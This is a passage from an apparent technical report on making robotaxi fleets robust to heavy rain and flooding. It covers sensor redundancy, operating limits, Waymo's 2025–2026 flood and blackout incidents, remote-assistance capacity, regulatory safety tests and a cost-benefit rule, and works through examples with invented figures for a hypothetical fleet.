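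Whether cameras alone are enough depends mainly on how far they can see in bad conditions and whether the speed that range allows is acceptable. In simulator tests by Eichenseer and colleagues, a camera's detection range was a third shorter at night than by day, and adding lidar recovered most of the loss. A camera-only robotaxi can respond by driving more slowly, which may be adequate on snowy residential streets at 20 mph. On a fast road in spray, it may have to either drive too fast to stop within the distance it can see or hold up traffic. Leaving out lidar also saves less money as lidar gets cheaper. For the hypothetical fleet, heavy rain on faster roads is close to the worst case for cameras alone, and a developer who chose them would need very good measurements of R in spray.

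Aurora, which runs driverless freight trucks in Texas, widens its domain one condition at a time. It started in 2025 with daytime driving in fair weather, then added night driving and later rain. When only one condition has changed, engineers can more easily trace a new problem to its cause. Each step is still larger than the last, because the new condition combines with all the earlier ones. The approach suits freight because a haulier can plan loads around fixed routes and hours more easily than a taxi service can limit its riders to daytime trips.

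### Fixing safety before minimising cost

A developer needs a way to decide which of many possible parts it can leave out. Ferreira and Fallahi propose that engineers should first rule out every design that fails the safety requirements, then look for the cheapest of those that remain. This prevents a cost saving from making up for a missing capability, as it could if engineers combined safety and cost into a single score.

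One method starts by listing the capabilities the vehicle needs in each condition, such as detecting objects or finding lane boundaries. For every fault, engineers decide whether the vehicle should keep driving with reduced capability or only reach a minimal risk condition. This choice determines how much backup the vehicle needs. In one example, perception must retain 70 percent of the reference vehicle's performance if the vehicle drives on, but only 50 percent if it has to stop.

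A candidate design then has to pass two gates. For the first gate, engineers score each sensor by multiplying its clear-day strength at a task by the share that survives the weather and the share that survives the fault. They combine the sensors by multiplying together what each one lacks and subtracting the product from one. Take object detection in rain with one sensor of each kind. The camera scores 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, the lidar 0.68 and the radar 0.71, and the combined score is

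1 − (0.55 × 0.325 × 0.2875) ≈ 0.95

Without the radar, the sensing score falls to 0.82. Computers, brakes and other non-sensing parts are scored by the best unit still working. The capability as a whole takes the score of its weakest layer (sensing, computing, communication, power, or steering and braking), and that score must reach the capability's threshold in every combination of condition and fault. The second gate repeats the sensing check separately for the front, rear, left and right, because a car whose sensors are excellent on average may still detect almost nothing behind it.

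The combining rule can overrate a design. It would give four cameras pointing the same way a score of 0.91 for object detection in rain, although the same downpour degrades them all. Ferreira and Fallahi acknowledge that the rule is an approximation and that engineers have to model shared causes separately. For heavy rain, where shared causes are the main concern, that correction may matter more than the rest of the calculation.

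Their reference vehicle has 18 parts and failed the directional gate in six cases. The worst was measuring the speed of objects ahead in city fog after the radars had failed. The design passed once they let the vehicle stop, instead of driving on, after its cameras, lidars or radars failed. The rear camera was the only part they could remove on its own. Removing two parts failed in all 612 cases, which covered every pair under four sets of fault responses, but merging two sensors of the same kind worked in 130 of 192 cases.

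The cheapest design merged part of the rear lidar's function into the front lidar and cut the modelled lifetime cost by 5.55 percent. That cost covers hardware, integration, validation, maintenance and the work of making the change. Ferreira and Fallahi then varied 12 cost assumptions in 5,000 sampled combinations. The design saved money in every one, with a median saving of 4.8 percent and a minimum of 0.7 percent. They chose the ranges themselves, without production data, so the result shows only that the saving holds within those ranges. The sensor scores, thresholds and costs are all synthetic, and the six modelled conditions are all urban, with no snow or freeway driving.

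The 5.55 percent saving on vehicles also leaves out the cost of interrupted trips, towing and idle vehicles, even though the cheapest design passes the gates only if the vehicle stops after four of the five kinds of sensor fault. A real fleet might spend more on recoveries than it saves on vehicles. Extra stops on a wet freeway would also add danger, which the gates do not count because they check only whether the vehicle can stop. The hypothetical operator would have to add the risk of each stop before using such a result.

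Even with measured data, the answer would depend on the thresholds. Ferreira and Fallahi express them relative to the reference vehicle, so a design can meet a 70 percent threshold even if the reference vehicle itself performs inadequately in heavy rain. Choosing a threshold also trades cost against risk, and the later cost calculation does not show this trade. A developer can show it by running the search at several thresholds, such as 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and reporting the cost of the cheapest allowed design at each.

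## Limiting operation and using remote help

A developer can also use an operating limit to keep vehicles away from a condition instead of designing for it. Limits can be applied quickly. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of its April 2026 flood incident, long before it had an engineering remedy. But the operator loses service whenever a limit applies, and some vehicles will meet the excluded condition anyway. Those vehicles have to detect the problem, stop in a suitable place and, in most fleets, request help from a person.

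| Measure | Running cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Closing roads on the map | Longer routes and lost trips | The hazard appears on a road that nobody closed |
| Pausing service in bad weather | Lost fares and idle vehicles | The pause starts after the streets have flooded |
| Monitoring conditions on board | Needless stops | The monitor has no limit for the condition that matters |
| Stopping in a minimal risk condition | Recovery crews, towing and delays to other traffic | The vehicle blocks the road |
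| Asking remote staff | Wages around the clock | Many vehicles ask at once |

### Closing roads and pausing service

Engineers close a road to automated vehicles by marking it in the map the vehicles use to plan routes, either permanently or only under stated conditions, such as a forecast of heavy rain. This works well for a hazard that stays in one place, like an underpass that floods in most storms. The effect on service depends on the road network. Closing a dead-end street affects almost no trips, but closing the only freeway ramp near an airport could lengthen hundreds of trips a day.

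Storms move, so operators also pause service across a whole city. The dispatch software stops accepting rides, and the vehicles finish their trips and then park or return to a depot. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that Waymo did this in the Bay Area on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service. An official warning is a convenient trigger because anyone can check afterwards whether the company acted on it. However, a warning may cover a whole region in which only a few dozen streets will flood, and the water may already be rising when it comes.

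An operator that wants to pause its fleet earlier has to act on the probability of flooding. If a pause costs *C*, and leaving the fleet out in a flood costs *L* on average, pausing is cheaper whenever the chance of flooding exceeds C/L. With invented figures of $60,000 for a pause and $400,000 for a flood with the fleet on the road, the operator should pause at a 15 percent chance. But if $250,000 of the loss falls on other people, such as a patient in a delayed ambulance, a company that counts only its own $150,000 will wait until the chance reaches 40 percent. A reviewer who finds that a fleet always pauses late should check which losses the operator included in *L*.

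### The San Antonio flood and the pauses that followed

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for flood water, then drove in and was swept into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*. Nobody was hurt. The sensors detected the water, but the software responded wrongly. Waymo told NHTSA that any of the 3,791 recalled driving systems might do the same on a higher-speed road.

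Waymo's interim remedy of tighter weather controls and changed maps altered where and when its cars drove. Waymo described no change to how a car responds once it meets deep water, so the remedy depended on keeping cars away from floods.

Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy. NHTSA's reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the remedy as not supplied and requires an amended report describing it. The Los Angeles Times covered the recall again in late November and mentioned the tighter weather limits and the extra safeguards Waymo had said it was working on, but no final remedy. Any amended report would appear in NHTSA's recall docket, which is worth checking before relying on either source.

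About a month after the interim remedy, Waymo cars encountered floodwater in Atlanta. One needed recovery and a handful of others were held up, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, and the company paused service in the city. Waymo also paused service in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio that month, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. San Antonio had already had the longest shutdown in the company's history, according to a news report quoted in *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes* on the Houston blog Off the Kuff. Pausing service in five cities gives up a lot of operation to avoid water that covers a few streets for a few hours.

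Waymo paused service in San Francisco shortly after 11 a.m. on 18 November during a storm. It had followed the storm for hours and had already cut the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported from videos that cars were standing in flooded intersections before the pause. The mayor counted at least five stranded vehicles. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded crossing, and remote staff tried for half an hour before they got it into the right-hand lane.

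A rainfall limit alone might not have kept those cars off the streets. Downtown San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain that day, a record for the date since 1918. Even if all of it had fallen within six hours, the average would have been about 10 mm/h, near the bottom of the heavy class and far below the 50 mm/h limit of the hypothetical fleet's extension. The rain was surely heavier in short bursts, but the streets flooded because the drains could not keep up. To avoid floods, a fleet needs limits based on drains, tides and road levels as well as rain.

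Five days later Waymo paused much earlier, shutting down its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company cited forecasts of a severe atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air), unusually high tides and official safety advisories. The city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so Waymo lost fewer trips than it would have in an ordinary week, though the pause fell just before Thanksgiving.

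The cars made opposite errors in April and November. In San Antonio the vehicle kept going when it should have stopped, while in San Francisco vehicles stopped where they blocked traffic. A software change that only made the cars more likely to stop for water would reduce the first error and increase the second. To fix both, a vehicle has to recognise the water early enough to turn onto another road before reaching it.

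### Checking conditions during the drive

ODD monitoring detects conditions that forecasts and maps miss. When a live reading crosses a limit in the specification, the software slows, reroutes or stops the vehicle. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses the example of a car that parks itself. The method starts from a hazard, such as failing to see a pedestrian, traces its causes back to measurable conditions, and gives each condition numerical limits. The readings then enter a Bayesian network, which models how each condition changes the probability that the detector works. The network produces a confidence score and a measure of that score's uncertainty, so the car can become more cautious before it reaches a hard boundary.

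A monitor can fail when its categories are too broad. One monitor's heavy rain category starts at 0.77 cm per hour and has no upper limit, so a cloudburst gets the same label as a heavy shower. Its road surface categories include wet, snow-covered and gravel, but not flooded. Leaving out flooding is reasonable in a car park, but on a freeway the same monitor would report a flooded dip as a wet road.

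The two researchers also had software refine the boundaries from simulated drives, using decision trees, which split the data by one threshold after another. One resulting rule puts every speed above about 44 km/h outside the ODD in certain light and fog conditions. Another allows speeds above about 57 km/h in the same conditions if the rain stays below a threshold. These two rules conflict, so an engineer has to check learned rules for contradictions before a vehicle uses them.

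Even a good monitor causes many needless stops, because harmless conditions are far more common than dangerous ones. The hypothetical fleet meets five flooded dips per million miles. Suppose it also meets 2,000 harmless puddles over that distance, and its monitor flags 95 percent of the floods and 1 percent of the puddles (all these figures are invented). The monitor would then flag about 5 floods and 20 puddles per million miles, so about four out of five alarms would be false. At 10 million miles a year, the fleet would make about 200 unnecessary stops or detours, many of them on fast wet roads. Engineers can reduce this number by making the vehicle slow down and check again first, which has few drawbacks if it detects the water early.

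### Stopping as a fallback

When nothing else works, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, though the smallest available risk may still be large. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) distinguish this condition from a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. Several of them had earlier simulated a vehicle braking in a straight line on an urban road with another car behind it, varying the braking force and the follower's reaction time. They concluded that, under their assumptions, this fallback could be unsafe. They therefore want the vehicle to examine its surroundings and choose where to stop.

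A vehicle that has to stop on a wet freeway can usually do so in its lane, on the shoulder or at the next exit, but it needs working sensors, steering and brakes to reach the shoulder or the exit. Where it stops matters even more in a flood, because a car in rising water may soon start to float. An operator should separately count the stops that end in a traffic lane, because they cause most of the danger and delay for other people. The operator itself pays for crews and tow trucks, which will be slow to reach the vehicle in the weather that stopped it.

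### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance the ADS keeps driving, whereas in remote driving a distant person steers and brakes in real time. Waymo described its remote assistance in a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published. The vehicle sends a question, an available agent answers it, and the software decides whether to follow the advice. The exchange takes seconds, and agents do not watch vehicles continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 vehicles, and half worked in the Philippines.

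Such staffing is affordable only because the vehicles' questions are short and rare, but nobody outside the companies knows how rare they are. All seven developers that Senator Edward Markey asked refused to say how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Remote advice can also be wrong. According to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out, then asked an agent in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. There was no crash. Waymo says its software can reject unsafe suggestions, but here the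 car followed the agent's mistaken answer. A developer who counts remote staff as a safety measure has to include their errors in the hazard analysis.

Remote driving depends much more on the radio link. Waymo's median delay to its overseas staff is 250 milliseconds each way. Sending a picture to them and a command back would therefore take half a second, in which a car at 65 mph travels nearly 15 metres, not counting the person's reaction time. Developers who permit direct control therefore restrict it to very low speeds. As a last resort, Tesla's remote staff can take over a vehicle moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. Specially trained Waymo staff have a tool to prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

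Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that the ODD should determine the choice between the two, but that developers usually pick assistance because it is easier to build. They compare the options across the six layers of the PEGASUS model for a driverless truck that runs between depots, mostly on highways. Remote driving is better at roadworks and crash scenes because a person can steer through several hundred metres of improvised lanes, whereas an assistant can only help the truck along from a standstill. Neither helps with sudden moves by other traffic, because there is no time to hand over. Assistance is better where the network is patchy, since a delayed answer only prolongs a stop. In bad weather, a remote driver can interpret a half-hidden lane marking, while an assistant is more useful for rerouting trucks around a storm.

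Their comparison is based on reasoning about use cases, not on measurements, and Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving. Regardless, a remote assistant never takes over the driving, so the ADS must be able to drive every kind of road in its ODD. A developer who relies on assistance therefore has to engineer the whole extension, whereas remote drivers could cover a difficult stretch that the ADS cannot handle.

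Brettin and colleagues describe a gap in the plan to use remote drivers outside the ODD. Suppose an ADS stops at roadworks outside its ODD and a remote driver takes the vehicle through. If the connection fails halfway, the driver can no longer control the vehicle, and the ADS is in conditions it was not designed for. Since no operator can guarantee a mobile connection, they propose limiting the ODD for remote operation to situations where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without the connection, using a system designed for that purpose.

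Remote driving would help the hypothetical fleet little in heavy rain on faster roads. Speeds are high, the remote driver sees through the same wet cameras, and the vehicle would still need to stop by itself if the link dropped. Remote assistance is useful for choosing routes and handling requests from a stopped vehicle, and a creep tool like Waymo's would help clear a lane. None of these makes up for sensors that cannot detect far enough ahead in spray.

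### When many vehicles ask at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Around 5 p.m. requests began arriving faster than staff could answer them. Cars waiting at intersections for answers added to the congestion, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended rides.

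Waymo (2026) later reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Several accounts misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice the number of Waymo vehicles in the area.

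City records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) show that a small share of bad stops was enough to do harm. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher trying to get that car moved was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told companies to avoid the area. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that its crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles. Since July 2026, California has required operators to let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds.

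Most reports from the public came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending rides leaves the cars on the street, and some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that remote help may be unable to clear such a jam if it treats each vehicle separately, because somebody has to decide which car moves first.

A simple queue shows why the collapse is so abrupt. Suppose the hypothetical operator has 100 vehicles on the road and four remote agents (all figures are invented). On an ordinary day, each vehicle asks one question an hour, which takes an agent half a minute, so the agents are busy about a fifth of the time. Then a storm floods many streets. Each vehicle now asks a question after every five minutes of driving, and each question takes an agent a minute. The four agents can answer four vehicles a minute,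 and each answered vehicle drives for five minutes, so only about 20 vehicles are moving at any time. The other 80 stand still, each waiting around 19 minutes for an agent.

If a vehicle drives for *d* minutes between questions and each answer takes *s* minutes, *k* agents can support at most

N = k × (d + s) / s

vehicles. On the ordinary day that is 484 vehicles, and in the storm it is 24. The operator can hire more agents, but it would need at least 17 to keep all 100 vehicles moving. It can reduce the number of questions, or it can withdraw three-quarters of the fleet before the storm arrives. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the senator that it watches how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer vehicles available when necessary, which amounts to enforcing this limit continuously.

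Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The timing supports that view, since Waymo had detected dark signals from about noon, five hours before its staff fell behind. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and had not adapted them in time. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a blacked-out region, so that cars there ask less often. Both changes address power cuts, but a flood or an earthquake would raise different questions. A better general test is to calculate *N* for each kind of emergency and compare it with the number of vehicles on the road.

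Waymo says the ADS usually resolves a request for help before an agent responds, but in the same episode some vehicles waited at the dark signals. A reviewer should ask which kinds of request keep a vehicle stopped until a person replies, and how many vehicles could send such requests during a single event.

### When a limit is good enough

An operating limit can be a sound permanent choice when the condition is rare, the operator can predict it, and few people want to travel in it. The highest tides of the year meet all three criteria. Astronomers can predict them years ahead, and they flood known streets. Keeping robotaxis off those streets also keeps them out of the way of emergency crews. Spending a large sum to enable robotaxis to drive through seawater would be hard to justify.

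Cloudbursts are harder to handle by limiting operation. For the hypothetical fleet, rain above 50 mm/h is rare and usually brief, so riders would lose little if the fleet stayed out of it. But a cloudburst can form over a freeway while a vehicle is on it. The vehicle then has to slow down and find a way off the road in conditions that the ODD excludes, and the developer has to engineer and test at least that response. A limit therefore saves less engineering when the excluded condition can arrive with little warning.

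The developer can estimate how much expected harm a limit prevents. In the invented figures for the hypothetical fleet, flood water causes $100,000 of expected harm per million miles. If closures and pauses prevent four in five encounters, and the rest are as dangerous as average, the harm falls to $20,000. But the remaining encounters are probably with floods that nobody forecast, on roads nobody had closed, and these may be more dangerous than average. If the chance of a crash in them were 3 percent instead of 1 percent, the remaining harm would be $60,000, and the limit would have removed less than half the risk.

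An operator is using a limit to postpone engineering if its vehicles keep meeting the condition the limit was meant to exclude and it responds each time by restricting operation further. Waymo's flood restrictions fit this description so far. They were a defensible first step, since no adequately tested software fix could have reached the fleet the same day, and the company called them interim. But its cars met floodwater again in Atlanta a month later and in San Francisco seven months later. Floods recur in most of the cities Waymo serves, often with little warning, and on some of those days people badly want a ride.

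Limits also tend to last because they keep the developer from gathering the evidence needed to lift them. A fleet parked during storms collects no data on driving in them, so the developer has to send out test vehicles with specialists on board, as Waymo does for snow. Without such a programme, a temporary limit is likely to become permanent through neglect.

The hypothetical operator could guard against this by setting a trigger for each limit when adopting it. For flood closures, it might count the flooded roads its vehicles encounter despite the closures, and commit to funding better water detection if the count exceeds one per million miles. At 10 million miles a year, that would be more than ten encounters, enough to judge within a year or so whether the closures work. The operator should also record the hours and trips lost to each limit, because engineering becomes easier to justify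 as more vehicles have to stay parked.

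## Deciding how much robustness to pay for

The hypothetical operator can protect its fleet from flood water by closing roads or by paying engineers to make the vehicles recognise deep water. To choose, it needs a standard that the fleet must meet whatever the cost, which engineers call an acceptance test, and a way to decide how much more to spend once the fleet meets it. Laws focus on the standard and leave most of the spending to the developer's judgement.

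### What regulators accept as safe

The most common test of whether a vehicle is safe enough is the absence of unreasonable risk. American vehicle law uses this test, the California DMV applies it to permits, and it appears in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral views. A developer may release a vehicle with known hazards if it can argue that the risk from them is small enough, but a regulator may reject that argument. Regulators can also apply the test to a single defect, so NHTSA can require a recall for one dangerous behaviour even if the vehicle's overall record is excellent.

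British employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the duty, has never fixed a ratio. In its evidence on the Sizewell B nuclear power station, it suggested spending up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. Nuclear, rail and offshore operators work under ALARP, but it is not the usual legal test for road vehicles. It is still useful to a robotaxi developer because it requires a company to keep paying for worthwhile measures after its vehicles have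 met a safety threshold.

Germany's transport ministry appointed an ethics commission, which wrote in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017) that licensing an automated system is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. The commission called this condition a positive balance of risks, and engineers now usually call it "positive risk balance". Under this test, a developer may release an imperfect vehicle provided total harm falls. The commission was advisory, and it also wanted developers to keep reducing harm after release.

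Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard than the average human driver. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they improve road safety in Great Britain. The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on dangerous driving. Average crash figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a vehicle could beat the average and still fall short of the British standard. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

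The two comparisons with human drivers can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose traffic on a wet freeway moves at 65 mph, although drivers can see a stopped car from only 80 metres and can brake at only 4 m/s² (all figures here are invented). A typical driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking would hit the car at about 53 mph. A robotaxi travelling at 60 mph that starts braking after half a second would hit it at about 31 mph. A careful driver with the typical driver's reactions would have slowed to just under 45 mph and stopped in time. On this scenario alone, the robotaxi does better than the typical driver, so it passes on positive risk balance, but it fails against the careful driver. A regulator would still have to decide whether careful people actually drive at 45 mph when everyone else is doing 65.

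Regulators already use formulas to define a careful driver for some motorway systems. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* covers UN Regulation 157, which sets rules for Level 3 systems. For three kinds of motorway event, two models separate the crashes a system must avoid from those it could not be expected to prevent. The driver in the regulation's guidance brakes at up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²), which is impossible on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s². A developer extending a vehicle's domain to heavy rain therefore has to rebuild the reference driver for wet roads, and a reviewer should check the assumed grip and reaction time.

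### The current UN and EU rules

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted rules for automated driving that combine two of these tests. When the draft passed its first committee, Connected Automated Driving (2026), a European website, reported that an ADS must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must run audited safety management systems and monitor their vehicles' performance after release.

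The rules exist in two legal forms. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and each country decides for itself whether to adopt it. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly will not (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*). UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of it on 30 July 2026. It will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object.

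Neither form is likely to settle an argument about heavy rain. Sidley notes that the global regulation contains no numerical performance thresholds and relies on the developer's safety case. Proposed guidance on the competent and careful driver, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, leaves manufacturers to explain how they define that driver. They may use data on a population of drivers, rules of good behaviour or a mixture, and the guidance does not presume any of these is better. Two developers could therefore define the driver differently and both comply. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

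The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules for driverless vehicles. It defines the older term "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD, so equal risk is not unreasonable. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. The words "overall level of risk" could let a developer offset extra crashes in the rain with safer driving in the dry, though "comparable … situations" suggests that it should compare rain with rain. A reviewer should insist that the developer compare its vehicle with manual driving within the ODD extension itself.

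EU rules also limit how many vehicles a manufacturer can spread the cost of a safety measure across. Under the small-series scheme, a manufacturer may register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the limit in March 2026, but only for automated valet parking.

### The rule for a single measure

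An acceptance test does not tell a developer which measures to buy. For that, the developer can compare the cost of each with the harm it would prevent, and pay a fixed cost *F* if

F < M × h × d

where *M* is the number of miles the fleet will drive in the new conditions, *h* the harm the measure averts per mile, and *d* a disproportion factor. With *d* = 1, the developer spends up to a dollar to avert a dollar of harm. A higher factor tilts the decision towards safety, as ALARP does. Rearranging the formula gives the factor a measure needs, F/(M × h), and the mileage at which it pays for itself, F/(h × d). If the measure also needs parts on every vehicle, the developer adds their cost to *F*. Only miles in the new conditions belong in *M*. A company that counted its dry-weather miles when pricing flood detection would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

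To express harm in dollars, analysts need a value for deaths and injuries. The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, web page updated March 2026) puts it at $14.2 million for 2025. At that value, a million people would each pay $14.20 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death, for a total of $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes.

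The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) values injuries on the same basis, as fractions of a death. A serious injury counts as 10.5 percent of a death, or about $1.5 million at the current figure. The hypothetical fleet's flood crashes average $2 million each, which would correspond to one death in about every seven crashes if they caused no other harm.

### The hypothetical fleet's choice

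If the operator did nothing, the rain hazards in its hazard table would cause $20 million of expected harm over 50 million miles. It is considering four measures, all with invented figures:

| Measure | Cost | Harm averted | Disproportion factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip control | $3 million | $4.2 million | 0.71 |
| Sensor cleaning | $4 million | $4.2 million | 0.95 |
| Flood detection | $6 million | $4.0 million | 1.5 |
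| Excluding flood-prone roads | $1 million in lost trips | $3.75 million | 0.27 |

With a factor of 1, grip control is clearly worth buying, sensor cleaning is barely worth buying, and flood detection is not. Flood detection would be worth buying with a factor of 1.5, or if the fleet drove 75 million miles.

That comparison is between flood detection and doing nothing, but the operator could also exclude the flood-prone roads. Detection costs $6 million and leaves $1 million of flood harm, for a total of $7 million. Exclusion costs $1 million and leaves $1.25 million, for a total of $2.25 million.

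The gap narrows as the fleet drives more, because the operator pays for detection once but loses trips every year. Per million miles, exclusion costs $20,000 in lost trips and leaves $25,000 of harm, while detection leaves $20,000 of harm. Detection therefore saves $25,000 per million miles and recovers its $6 million cost after 240 million miles, or 24 years at the planned mileage. Multiplying the harm by 3 lowers the break-even point to about 171 million miles, and multiplying it by 10 lowers it to about 86 million. All three distances are well beyond the fleet's 50 million miles, so the operator should exclude the roads.

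The operator could also use both the exclusion and detection. If detection caught four-fifths of the floods that the exclusion missed, it would avert another $1 million in harm at a cost of $6 million, six times the benefit. Under the figures from the Sizewell evidence, a company would have to buy it where the risk to the public is high and could refuse it where the risk is low. No other decision in the example depends on the fleet's initial risk.

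With grip control, sensor cleaning and the exclusion in place, the operator spends $8 million and expects $7.85 million of residual harm. Grip and sensing problems each account for $1.8 million of that harm, flood water for $1.25 million, and other drivers' behaviour for $3 million. None of the four measures reduces the harm from other drivers, so the engineers should try to reduce it next, perhaps with longer following distances.

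The residual harm is $157,000 per million miles. For a rough comparison, NHTSA estimated the total harm from American crashes in 2019 at $1.37 trillion, or about $420,000 per million miles driven. Falling below that average would be weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, because the average includes drunk drivers and city streets, and freeways are much safer per mile than other roads. The operator would have to find how much harm human drivers cause on the same roads in the same rain. The fleet has a positive risk balance only if they cause more than $157,000 per million miles.

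### Objections to the arithmetic

The developer decides which measures to adopt, but other people bear much of the harm. Suppose the company pays only part of the cost of its crashes, through insurance premiums, legal claims and lost business. The last column of the table shows how large its share must be before each measure is worth its cost to the company. It would exclude the roads if its share were above 27 percent, buy grip control above 71 percent, and buy sensor cleaning only above 95 percent. A developer paying half would therefore exclude the roads and leave its vehicles as they were. A reviewer can check whether a developer has counted only its own share by asking if the harm figures come from the company's claims records or cover everyone hurt.

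Counting everyone's harm equally does not fully answer the objection, because a passenger gets a ride in exchange for some risk, while a person standing beside a broken-down car gets only the risk. The German commission wrote that people who create mobility risks must not sacrifice those who take no part. The EU regulation forbids ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants. A developer can therefore apply a higher disproportion factor to harm that falls on outsiders. If half the harm that sensor cleaning averts would fall on them, doubling the weight of that half raises the benefit from $4.2 million to $6.3 million, and the purchase is no longer marginal.

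Another objection is that a good average does not excuse a defect the company could have fixed. This is a strong objection to positive risk balance, because a fleet could meet that standard while repeatedly hitting people in one particular situation. It is weaker against the decision rule, which applies to each measure separately. If a week's work would remove the fault, *F* is tiny and the developer has to do the work, however good the fleet's record.

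The hard cases are known defects that are expensive to fix. In 1973 Ford sent NHTSA a memo about fuel leaks in rollovers. It compared the $137 million cost of adding an $11 part to 12.5 million vehicles with $49.5 million of benefits from preventing burn deaths, injuries and vehicle fires. The magazine *Mother Jones* published the memo in 1977, during the scandal over fires in the Ford Pinto, and it became a symbol of corporate callousness, although it covered cars and light trucks generally. The cost was 2.8 times the benefit, so the part would have passed with a factor of 3. The memo used NHTSA's figure of $200,000 for the value of preventing a death, which is about $1.5 million in today's prices and roughly a ninth of the current value. At the current value, the part would pass without any factor.

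Courts and regulators may not accept a cost-benefit calculation. Waymo's flood recall went ahead even though nobody had been hurt and its record elsewhere was good. Philip Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that developers must meet legal and ethical constraints as well as reduce risk. A sensible developer combines the two approaches by listing behaviours it will not release regardless of cost, such as driving past a school bus with its stop arm out, and using the calculation for the rest. Ferreira and Fallahi similarly rule out unsafe designs before comparing costs.

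The rates are also guesses, and the guesses matter more for some choices than for others. Sensor cleaning passes by only 5 percent, and several reasonable changes reverse the result:

| Change to the assumptions | Harm averted by sensor cleaning, which costs $4 million |
|---|---|
| None | $4.2 million |
| Discount later years at 3 percent a year | $3.8 million |
| A quarter of the sensing harm comes from crashes that also involve poor grip | $3.5 million |
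| Use a low value of a statistical life | $2.4 million |

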